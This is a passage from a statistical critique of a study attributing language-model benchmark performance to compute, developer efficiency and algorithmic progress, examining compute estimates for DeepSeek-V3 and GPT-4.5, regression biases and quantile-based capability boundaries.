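Oddly, nearly all the measured progress falls between the earliest and middle periods, since the coefficient for the middle period, 0.702, is slightly higher than the one for the latest. Taken literally, the estimates imply that algorithms improved nearly eightfold in less than a year and then stopped improving. More likely, the estimates are too imprecise to date the progress. At 3.5x a year, the nine months between the middle and latest periods should have added about 0.3 to the coefficient, and the two coefficients have standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13. Excluding reasoning models may also contribute, since some of the progress of late 2024 went into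 those models.

It is also unclear how widespread this progress was among developers. In a regression on the major developers alone, the coefficient for the latest period is only 0.307, with a standard error of 0.230. This corresponds to a multiplier of 2.2, but the data are also consistent with no progress. Much of the 7.5 multiplier therefore seems to come from the other developers, who may have been catching up with methods that the major ones already had.

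### The developers' multipliers

The table converts the developer coefficients into compute multipliers, relative to the baseline of small developers. The approximate 95% intervals are based on the published standard errors, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Country | Coefficient (log-odds) | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 0.282 | 2.3x | 0.6x–8x |
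| Meta | United States | 0.535 | 4.8x | 1.0x–23x |
| Google | United States | 0.627 | 6.2x | 2.0x–19x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 0.667 | 7.0x | 2.3x–22x |
| Anthropic | United States | 0.740 | 8.7x | 0.2x–380x |
| OpenAI | United States | 0.805 | 10.5x | 0.2x–550x |
| xAI | United States | 0.890 | 13x | 0.2x–950x |
| 01-AI | China | 1.071 | 23x | 9x–57x |
| Microsoft | United States | 1.407 | 61x | 37x–99x |
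| Nvidia | United States | 1.412 | 61x | 41x–92x |

Every multiplier is above 1, so all ten companies appear to get more from their compute than small developers do. Dividing one company's multiplier by another's shows their relative efficiency, and by this measure Qwen appears about three times as efficient as DeepSeek. DeepSeek ranks last, which is surprising for a company known for cheap training, but its rank depends partly on the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3.

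The ranking shows no clear division by country. Chinese developers rank first, fourth and eighth from the bottom. The coefficients average 0.92 for the seven American companies and 0.67 for the three Chinese ones, a twofold American advantage in compute. Almost all of that advantage comes from Microsoft and Nvidia, whose small models benefited greatly from larger ones. Without those two, the American average is 0.72 and the advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.1.

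Efficiency also varies more within companies than between them. The most efficient company in the table is about 27 times as efficient as the least efficient one, while the spread within companies is 41-fold. Many models from a company near the top will therefore perform worse for their compute than a good model from a company near the bottom.

### Why the intervals are misleading

The very wide intervals for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make their multipliers look somewhat less useful than they are, and the narrow intervals for Microsoft and Nvidia make theirs look somewhat more precise than they are, because of how the standard errors work.

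Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer because models from one company tend to deviate from the line in the same direction. The clustering formula sums each company's residuals, and a large total indicates a shared deviation. But when the regression includes a separate term for a company, that term absorbs the company's average deviation, so its residuals sum to exactly zero. The formula therefore includes no uncertainty about the company's own average. The remaining standard error comes mainly from uncertainty about the slope and the baseline group.

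The same problem arises in studies where only one group receives a treatment. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) warns that clustered standard errors then "massively underestimate" the true uncertainty. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, says the usual formula also tends to be unreliable when clusters differ greatly in size. It recommends routinely checking the results with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on many simulated datasets. If the true standard error for Microsoft were five times the published 0.086, Microsoft's confidence interval would run from about 5x to 700x.

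The slope is the main source of uncertainty in the OpenAI coefficient. OpenAI's models use far more compute than those of the small developers, so estimating whether OpenAI is above the regression line requires extending the line across that gap. If the gap is 3.6 powers of ten, the slope's standard error of 0.192 produces an error of 0.69 in the coefficient, which accounts for all of the published standard error.

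Converting the coefficient to a multiplier also uses the slope, which makes the multiplier even more sensitive to errors in the slope. Lowering the slope by one standard error would raise OpenAI's coefficient to about 1.5 and its multiplier to about 320, while raising the slope by one standard error would reduce the multiplier to 1.3. An interval that holds the slope fixed leaves out this second effect.

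Other checks are more reassuring, although they do not address these problems. The researchers replaced the three periods with quarterly terms or a smooth trend in the release month, tried asymmetric logistic curves, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. The developer effects remained similar each time. These checks changed how the regression treats dates, scores and company lists, but a fault in the compute estimates or in the single slope could affect every version equally.

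### Does compute explain 80–90% of frontier performance?

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary by the research group's own project, states it this way, but the paper's abstract attributes 80 to 90% of performance *differences* at the frontier to compute. These are different claims, and the figures behind them support only a weak version of either.

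The researchers compare the best model from the earliest period in their data, Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with the best from the latest, GPT-4.5 (84.6%). They also compare two small models that score just above 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Minitron 4B came later and used about a fiftieth of the compute. The table shows how much each term contributes to the change in log-odds.

| Term | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
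|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model residual | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The residual is negative because Llama 2 70B scored much better than predicted and GPT-4.5 scored somewhat worse. For the small models, shared progress and the switch in developer from Google to Nvidia together made up for the fiftyfold cut in compute.

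The 80–90% figure comes from a different calculation, not from this table. The researchers add up the terms for a single model and work out what share of the total is due to compute. They get 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

The share attributed to compute depends on the unit used to measure compute, which is arbitrary. Llama 2 70B used 10^23.9 FLOP. If the unit is one FLOP, its log compute is 23.9 and its compute term is 18.9. If the unit is 10¹⁸ FLOP, its log compute is 5.9 and its compute term is 4.7. The fitted line is the same either way because the constant adjusts, but the calculation of the share leaves the constant out.

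The paper does not state what level of compute counts as zero in its shares, but this can be worked out from the published coefficients. A zero at 10¹⁸ FLOP reproduces both the 77% and the 88%. It also implies that compute's share falls by 26.3 points from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B, close to the published 26.6. The zero is probably there because multiplying parameters in billions by tokens in billions gives compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The logistic curve that the researchers print beside their raw data matches the scores only when compute is in that unit.

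Other units would have produced quite different headlines.

| Zero point for log compute | Compute's share for Llama 2 70B | Compute's share for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

The researchers interpret the rise from 77 to 88% as the frontier becoming more dependent on compute. The size of the rise also depends on the unit: it is 2 points in the top row of the table and 44 in the bottom row.

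The contributions to a change do not have this defect, because the choice of unit cancels when one model's compute term is subtracted from the other's. The +2.9 is 0.789 × (27.6 − 23.9), and that difference is the same in any unit. It is 115% of the total change, or 75% of the sum of the three positive contributions. So the general conclusion still holds that, between these two models, growth in compute contributed more than shared progress and the change of developer combined.

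Compute's share of the increase depends on the slope. If the slope of 0.467 from the upper half of the major developers' models applies across this range, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the increase (1.7 of 2.5) rather than all of it.

The choice of Llama 2 70B also matters. It is the best model of the earliest period only because GPT-4 is missing from the data. OpenAI released GPT-4 during that period, in March 2023, and it would surely have scored above 30%. Compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, but only about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate.

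The researchers repeated the exercise without the 16 models from LifeArchitect.AI, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best recent model, at 73.2%. Compute is again the largest contribution, at +1.5. The others are +0.7 for shared progress, −0.3 for the developer and −0.7 for the residual. These add up to +1.2, but the two scores differ by 1.8 and the paper gives a total of 2.5. At least one of the entries must be wrong, so this version supports the headline result less strongly than it might seem.

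### Is an advantage the same at every scale?

The equation has the same slope for every developer and adds a fixed amount for each one. A developer's multiplier is therefore the same at every scale. If Google gets 6.2 times as much from 10²² FLOP as a small developer does, it must also get 6.2 times as much from 10²⁶ FLOP.

The split at the median gives reason to doubt this, because the slope is 1.096 for the major developers' models below their median compute and 0.467 for those above it. The difference is about 2.4 times its standard error if one treats the two halves as independent, which is only roughly true because many of the same companies appear in both. Errors in the compute estimates may explain part of the flattening, since they make a slope shallower and the estimates are least reliable for the largest models. The flattening may also be real, with extra compute adding less to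 an MMLU-Pro score as models grow.

The order of the companies also changes between the halves. Microsoft is 18 times as efficient as Google among the models with less compute, but only 1.2 times as efficient among those with more. Microsoft appears 5.8 times as efficient as OpenAI in the full sample, but OpenAI appears 3.3 times as efficient as Microsoft among the higher-compute models alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the lower half, so the full-sample ranking relies on a single straight line to compare their large models with other companies' small ones.

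Nvidia's results are the most extreme. It is 46 times as efficient as Google in the lower half but less than 1/100,000 as efficient in the upper half. The latter figure is not credible and presumably reflects very few Nvidia models and a shallow slope. But it shows that Nvidia's 61x describes its small models and cannot be applied to a large one.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time and found no significant change. It was 0.64 in the earliest period, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.80 in the latest. The 95% interval for the change from the earliest to the latest period runs from −0.22 to +0.54, so the test can't rule out that the slope nearly doubled. It also doesn't show whether the slope changes with scale, because a curve that flattens at large scale could stay the same from year to year. They had too few models to run a similar test on the developer effects.

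Experiments by a team that also includes Thompson give more mixed results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's multiplier grew from 7.9x at a modest level of accuracy to 29x at a more demanding one, and the regression rules out such growth.

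But when they reversed four of the main changes made since 2017 in a modern transformer, its performance improved with compute at almost the same rate as before. Language models of 2022 to 2025 are nearly all transformers, so differences of this kind between developers might well act as constant multipliers. However, the networks in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters.

How a developer divides compute between parameters and training data can also give it an advantage that changes with scale. Researchers at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes perform similarly at small scale and diverge as compute increases, although the gain from the newer recipe stays below tenfold over much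 of the range in current use. A company that kept to the older recipe would lose little efficiency at 10²¹ FLOP but much more at 10²⁵.

### The same regression on mathematics

Mertens and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with MATH Level 5 scores for 785 models. Compute again accounts for the largest share of the best model's score, 75% in the earliest period and 73% in the latest, although these shares have the same problem with the zero. Shared progress rises from 7.5x to 11x, and developer effects contribute somewhat more to the improvement.

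The biggest difference is in the residuals, where the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 186-fold on MATH Level 5, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that some developers targeted mathematics, which fits the wide scatter in Epoch AI's data on the same benchmark. Some of the spread may come from differences in testing, since Hugging Face showed each model four worked examples before the question, while Epoch AI, which supplied 11 of the scores, showed none.

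The spread between a company's models changes a lot depending on the test, which suggests that efficiency is not a single general quality of a company. The multipliers in the table are best understood as efficiency at answering MMLU-Pro questions correctly.

### What a developer effect consists of

The developer effect is the average effect of everything that one company's models share and the baseline models lack. It can include any cause of a single model's residual that affects most of the company's models in the same way.

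The regression estimates only the combined effect. For example, a company's multiplier of 8 could come from better algorithms, better data and uncounted teacher compute, each contributing a factor of 2, or from better data alone. The scores and compute figures would be identical in both cases, so no statistical technique can tell them apart with these data.

More models from the same company would make the estimate of its developer effect more precise but wouldn't help separate the causes of that effect. Adding a fixed measure of talent, such as the company's typical number of researchers, wouldn't help either, because it is the same for all of the company's models and the developer term already absorbs its effect. An analyst could instead compare the ten developer effects with the companies' staff, data and methods, but would have only ten points, most of them very uncertain, to separate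 at least three causes.

Separating them requires information that varies within a company, or experiments that change one thing at a time. For algorithms, researchers can run an ablation, which removes one component from a training recipe and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues did this for activation functions, normalisation, optimisers and several other components, and most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The combined gain over an LSTM was 7.9x, but multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7x. So even with a measured gain for every technique a company uses, we could not simply multiply them to get the developer effect. Outsiders can also test only the techniques that the company has published.

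Measuring the effect of data requires the opposite experiment, with one fixed recipe and several datasets. There is little published evidence. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data selection gives a gain of at most 3x, but they consider the figure so uncertain that they leave it out of their totals. Data chosen to resemble a particular test could give a much larger gain on that test. Without new experiments, the kind of documentation that Liu and colleagues used would help, but only for models whose developers disclose their training data.

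In the cleanest design, two companies would each train one model on their own data and one on the other company's data, all with equal compute. Comparing the four scores would show how much of the performance gap between the companies comes from the data and how much from the training recipe. Commercial rivals have little reason to do this, but researchers could run the experiment using the work of developers that publish both their datasets and their training code.

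Talent is harder to isolate, partly because it works through the other causes. Good researchers are valuable largely because they find better algorithms and choose better data, so there may be no definite way to separate the effect of talent from that of data. It would be easier to study whether the efficiency of later models changes at both companies when a group of researchers leaves one for the other. This would need developer effects that vary over time, and therefore many more models per company and year than the MIT dataset contains. It would also be difficult to tell the researchers' general skill from the specific techniques they took with them.

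## DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5: how compute estimates change the result

The MIT study's argument about the frontier depends heavily on two models. GPT-4.5 is the best recent model in the full dataset. When the researchers exclude models whose compute estimates come from LifeArchitect.AI, the best recent model is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The dataset very probably overstates the training compute of both, by a factor of 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and at least 8 for GPT-4.5.

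### Total and active parameters in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula gives very different results for the two parameter counts:

6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 5.96 × 10²⁵ = 10^25.78

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.29 × 10²⁴ = 10^24.52

The MIT dataset lists 10^25.8, which matches the total-parameter result after rounding. Mertens and colleagues do not say that they used total parameters, and their description of the formula has no separate rule for mixture-of-experts models. Their use of total parameters is inferred from the match, but it is hard to see what else would produce this number.

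Only the active parameters should count, and the hardware figures confirm that the dataset's value is too high. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, which is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Running continuously at full 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The dataset's figure is three times that, which is impossible. The estimate based on active parameters implies a utilisation of 35% at the 16-bit rating, or 17% at the 8-bit one, which is plausible for a run that mixed the two formats. Epoch AI also leaves DeepSeek-V3 off its mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. At the dataset's figure of 6 × 10²⁵, it would have ranked fourth among the models with a numerical estimate.

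The inactive experts still contribute to the model's ability, since different tokens use different experts and the whole set can store more knowledge than 37 billion parameters could. Developers build such models because the design gets more capability from the same compute. The developer effect and the residual should capture this advantage, but counting arithmetic that the model never performed hides it.

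### How the correction affects DeepSeek

Overestimating DeepSeek-V3's compute by a factor of 18.1, or 1.26 powers of ten, made the regression's prediction 0.99 log-odds too high at the study's slope of 0.789. Correcting the estimate raises the model's residual from about 0.8 to 1.8.

The comparison with Llama 2 70B changes even more. The table uses the coefficients of the main regression and holds them fixed.

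| Change from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 71x | 3.9x |
| Compute | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model residual | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Total change in log-odds | +1.8 | +1.8 |

The first column also suggests why the published entries for this comparison do not add up. The printed total of +2.5 is correct for GPT-4.5, and the entries add up to it if the residual is −0.1 instead of the printed −0.7, so the −0.7 may be a copying error.

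With the corrected compute, the residual is the largest contribution to the gain, and compute supplies only about a quarter. DeepSeek-V3 answered far more questions correctly than Llama 2 70B after a training run only four times as large, but the residual doesn't show how. DeepSeek reported the score itself (75.9% before the correction for guessing). The score is for the chat version, which DeepSeek trained to reproduce the reasoning of another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and some of the 0.9 may come from that training.

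A proper correction would require refitting the regression. Moving one of 809 points would barely change the slope, but it would have a larger effect in the regression on the 61 major-developer models with the most compute. Correcting the point would also raise the DeepSeek coefficient. The size of the increase depends on how many of the company's other models in the dataset have the same error. If half of DeepSeek's models had their compute overstated 18-fold, its coefficient would rise from 0.28 to 0.78 and its multiplier from 2.3x to 9.7x. DeepSeek would then move from last place to the middle of the ranking, between Anthropic and OpenAI.

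Other companies' mixture-of-experts models need the same check, using each model's own ratio of total to active parameters. Few developers released such models before late 2023, so the corrections would mostly lower the compute estimates for later models, which would also raise the estimate of shared progress.

### GPT-4.5 and the limits of OpenAI's hardware

GPT-4.5 has no official parameter or token count to check. The dataset's figure of 10^27.6 FLOP (4.0 × 10²⁷) comes from outside estimates, but the chips OpenAI had available limit how large the true figure can be.

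In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 4.9 × 10²⁶. To reach 4.0 × 10²⁷ at the same utilisation, 100,000 chips would have had to run for more than three and a half years. Even at full 8-bit speed, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would have produced only 2.8 × 10²⁷.

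The cost is equally implausible. The run would have taken about 3.2 billion chip-hours, which would cost $6.4 billion at $2 an hour, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research and training compute in 2024.

The MIT dataset's figure for GPT-4.5, 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks unlikely even when compared with the capacity of later data centres. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a monthly capacity for the largest site in December 2025, ten months after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Using Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, that site would have needed about nine months to perform 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The figure is also four times the 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training that GPT-5, a later model, would have needed if OpenAI had kept to its earlier rate of growth, according to the Transformer article *Where have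 the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It appears to come from the model's benchmark scores, which would make it unsuitable for the regression, but it shows how far the estimates differ. The largest value on Epoch's list, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, is close to the top of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5.

The next table repeats the comparison between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 with each figure. The score rose by 2.5 log-odds in all four cases.

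| Compute for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Basis | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Contribution of compute | GPT-4.5's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10²⁷ | LifeArchitect.AI | about 5,000x | +2.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Top of hardware range | 600x | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Bottom of hardware range | 130x | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | 76x | +1.5 | +0.9 |

Mertens and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as less compute-efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's. Much of that difference may come from the compute estimate for GPT-4.5. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap between the two residuals falls from 1.3 to 0.6, and at the lowest hardware-based estimate it almost disappears. This assumes that the OpenAI coefficient does not change. If the dataset also overstates the compute of OpenAI's other models, a refit would raise the coefficient, and GPT-4.5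 would look less exceptional beside them.

Holding the slope fixed probably makes compute look less important than refitting it would. GPT-4.5 is at the high-compute end of the data, so lowering its compute estimate without changing its score makes the fitted line steeper. A line through these two models rises by 0.69 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute with the dataset's figure for GPT-4.5, and by 0.92 with 5 × 10²⁶. Both numbers also include shared progress, so they show the direction of the change but aren't estimates of the slope.

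### How random errors flatten the slope

Both of these errors are overestimates, but errors that are too high as often as too low also bias the regression by making the fitted slope too shallow. Some models have very high recorded compute only because someone overestimated it. Their scores reflect their true compute, which is lower, so they pull the right-hand end of the line down. Underestimated models pull the left-hand end up.

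If V is the variance of the true log compute across models and E is the variance of the errors, then

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

If the true slope is 1.0, V is 1.0 and E is 0.25, the fitted slope is 0.8. A model 0.5 above the line then appears to have a compute multiplier of 10^(0.5/0.8), or 4.2, whereas the true slope would give 10^0.5, or 3.2. The error in the slope makes the model's developer look a third more efficient.

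Epoch AI's confidence grades give a rough idea of how large E might be. An estimate is "confident" if the developer reports the details directly, or if only the utilisation is missing, since its range of 30 to 50% is narrow. An estimate is "likely" if the number format is unknown, which can change the result fourfold. It is "speculative" if the training time and the hardware are guesses. The table shows what would happen if every estimate in a dataset had the same grade, again with the true slope and V both equal to 1.0.

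| Grade | 90% of estimates are within | Error variance | Fitted slope | Multiplier for a residual of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | – | 0 | 1.00 | 3.2x |
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 3.5x |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 4.8x |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 8.1x |

Adding developer and period terms to the regression makes this problem worse. Some companies train larger models than others, and later models tend to be larger, so these terms account for part of the true variation in compute but none of the random error. If they account for half of V and the error variance stays at 0.25, the fitted slope falls to 0.67 and the multiplier rises to 5.6. A regression that separates developers therefore needs more accurate compute data than one that doesn't.

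Errors in the compute estimates probably flatten the slope only mildly in the full MIT sample, because most of the 809 models are open-weight, with known parameter counts and token counts that the researchers collected by hand. The errors are likely to be much larger among the models with the most compute, where the slope is 0.467, compared with 1.096 for the major developers' smaller models. But random error alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the true slope were 1.096 in both halves, the error variance in the upper half would have to be 1.35 times the true variance. If the true variance were 0.5, the estimates would have 90% intervals of about a factor of 22, nearly as imprecise as Epoch AI's lowest grade. Overestimates concentrated at the very top, like GPT-4.5's, would flatten the line further.

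If the compute estimates for all of one company's models are off by the same factor, the developer term absorbs the error and the slope does not change. For example, if the dataset overstates the compute of every OpenAI model threefold, OpenAI's published multiplier of 10.5x is too low by a factor of exactly three and should be about 32x.

Estimates inferred from benchmark scores introduce another bias, because they tend to put a model on the regression line even when its true compute would put it elsewhere. Epoch AI tested its method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The model scored as well as others trained with several times its compute, so the method counted its efficiency as extra compute. A regression that used such an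 estimate would show little or nothing unusual about the developer.

GPT-4.5, by contrast, may have performed worse than expected for its training compute. The compute inferred from its scores is below the entire range estimated from hardware, and Transformer described the release as widely seen as disappointing.

Estimates from hardware avoid this circularity, but they often rely on guesses too. In a study of what drove the growth of frontier training runs after 2018, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. When nobody has reported the number format, Epoch assumes 16-bit arithmetic if the chip runs faster in that format. A developer that trained in 8-bit without saying so could have performed more operations than Epoch estimates.

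### Reinforcement learning and the compute that 6ND omits

The token count in 6ND normally covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, so the estimate leaves out the compute used in any later training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates many answers to a problem, software scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about another six.

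The omission hardly matters for most models in the MIT dataset. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. Mertens and colleagues included fine-tuning tokens where developers disclosed them. In the subsample with both counts, their results were much the same with or without these tokens.

Until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI assumes that the extra training for those first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

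Adding 30% to a model's recorded compute would raise its predicted score by 0.09 log-odds. But Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. At the study's slope, a tenfold increase in compute raises the predicted score by 0.79, so counting the missing operations would correct only about a ninth of the error. The main problem is that an operation of reinforcement learning seems to have improved performance much more than an operation of pre-training, while a regression on total compute gives them equal weight.

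The missing compute may not have stayed small for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the MIT data ends, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on tasks such as programming. It would presumably have been well above the line in the MIT regression.

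When Mertens and colleagues put the ten excluded reasoning models back into the data, the shares of variation did not change. Progress at the frontier depended less on scale, but compute remained the largest contributor.

### Which of the study's results hold

Mertens and colleagues call including the uncertain figures for closed models "a worthwhile trade-off". Their main check is to repeat the frontier comparison without the LifeArchitect.AI figures. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best recent model in the comparison, but its compute is also overestimated, so the check replaces one overestimate with another. None of their other checks varies the compute estimates.

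More compute clearly goes with higher scores, as shown by hundreds of open-weight models whose compute is reasonably well known. Compute also remains the largest contributor to the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 at every value in the table. At the bottom of the hardware range, it contributes +1.7, while shared progress and the change of developer together contribute about +1.0. But compute no longer accounts for the entire rise at any plausible value, contrary to the paper's claim that it can.

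The frontier comparison doesn't generalise to DeepSeek-V3, where shared progress and the model's own residual each contribute more than compute. DeepSeek-V3 closed most of the score gap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 with only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. GPT-4.5 still scored higher, 84.6% against 73.2%, so this does not show that efficiency can replace compute at the very top.

The claim that the frontier is becoming more dependent on compute also fails. It rests on compute's share rising from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5, and that rise already depended on an arbitrary unit. Even in the researchers' own unit, GPT-4.5's share is 80% if its training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 74% if it used 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the share could have risen slightly or fallen since Llama 2 70B. DeepSeek-V3's share is 65%.

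Removing the errors in the compute estimates would probably shrink the 41-fold spread within companies but not eliminate it. If the residuals and the errors are both roughly normal, and every compute estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, the corrected spread would be about 27-fold. With the error variance of 0.25 used above, it would be about tenfold. The ranking of the ten companies is less robust, and DeepSeek probably ranks last because of how the researchers counted parameters.

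## The best score attainable at a given compute

Mertens and colleagues compare each model with a typical one of equal compute, an undemanding standard when most of the models are modified versions of popular base models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade (2026) instead estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They call this the capability boundary. They measure compute as the pre-training compute of the base model, so all modified versions of the same base model have the same value.

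### Fitting the top of the range

Quantile regression places a curve so that a chosen share of the points, here 98%, lies below it. It does this by minimising a total error, to which each model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve and each model below adds 0.02 times its distance. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and 5 of them lie above the curve. Raising the curve by one point removes 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 from the error and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the curve moves up. With 2 models above and 98 below, both amounts are 1.96 and the curve stays where it is.

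The curve itself is S-shaped:

boundary score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀(C)))

Here y₀ is the lowest score the curve can take and y₀ + L is the highest. b can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute grows. If y₀ is 0 and L is 1, this is the straight line in log-odds that Mertens and colleagues use. Estimating y₀ and L allows for scores above zero from guessing and for benchmarks where scores level off well below 100%.

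A curve fitted to the best score at each level of compute would partly measure how many models people had tried, because the best of 500 models will usually beat the best of 20 even if the two groups are equally good. A single outlier can also distort the maximum. One modification of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which its creator named "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models with the same base reached 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but the name suggests that the model was tuned to score well on benchmarks.

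### Attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP

The researchers combined about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with results from their own tests of about 2,400 open-weight models. The leaderboard's second version has six benchmarks. The table gives the boundary on each at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the training compute of Llama 2 70B. The last column gives the scores from refitting the same data at the 50th percentile.

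| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | 53.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | 55.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | 40.8% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | 20.6% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | 42.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | 31.5% |

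These scores are not corrected for guessing, so the boundary on GPQA is only 17 points above chance. The gap between the two columns is widest for mathematics and instruction following, the two skills that improve most with post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that developers' original base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

Larger base models often scored lower than smaller ones. The best attainable score for post-trained models rose with compute much more consistently. The researchers conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the base model's score.

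### Which boundaries stayed in place

To test whether a boundary remains valid, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, and then each of the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and checked what share of models in the next period fell below it. Coverage error is the difference between that share and the intended 98%.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points in every test. On MATH Level 5, nearly 5% of later models exceeded the earlier boundary, more than twice the intended share, and the excess appeared in all three tests. The IFEval boundary rose sharply after mid-2024, but by the last test almost no new models exceeded the previous boundary.

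Staying within 2 points is limited evidence that a boundary is stable, because the test can detect a boundary that is too low but hardly ever one that is too high. If the boundary were set at a score of 100%, every model would be below it, and the coverage error would still be only 100 − 98 = 2 points. The four stable boundaries seem to be slightly too high. On MMLU-Pro, only about 0.4% of models exceeded the boundary in the periods used to fit it, and about 0.8% did in the following periods. Both are under the intended 2%, so the true 98th percentile could have risen a little without causing the boundary to fail the test.

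The same problem affects the comparison with a boundary that ignores compute, so the coverage figures alone do not establish that compute helps to predict the top scores. Average calibration error is the size of the coverage error averaged over different levels of compute. In later periods, it was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a single flat boundary for all models. But an absurd boundary at 100% would have had an error of 2.0 points, lower than either. The penalty used to fit the curve is a fairer measure because it also counts the distance to all the models below. A boundary at 100% would do far worse on that measure, and including compute reduced the error in later periods by 21%, so compute clearly helps to predict the top scores.

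### Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS

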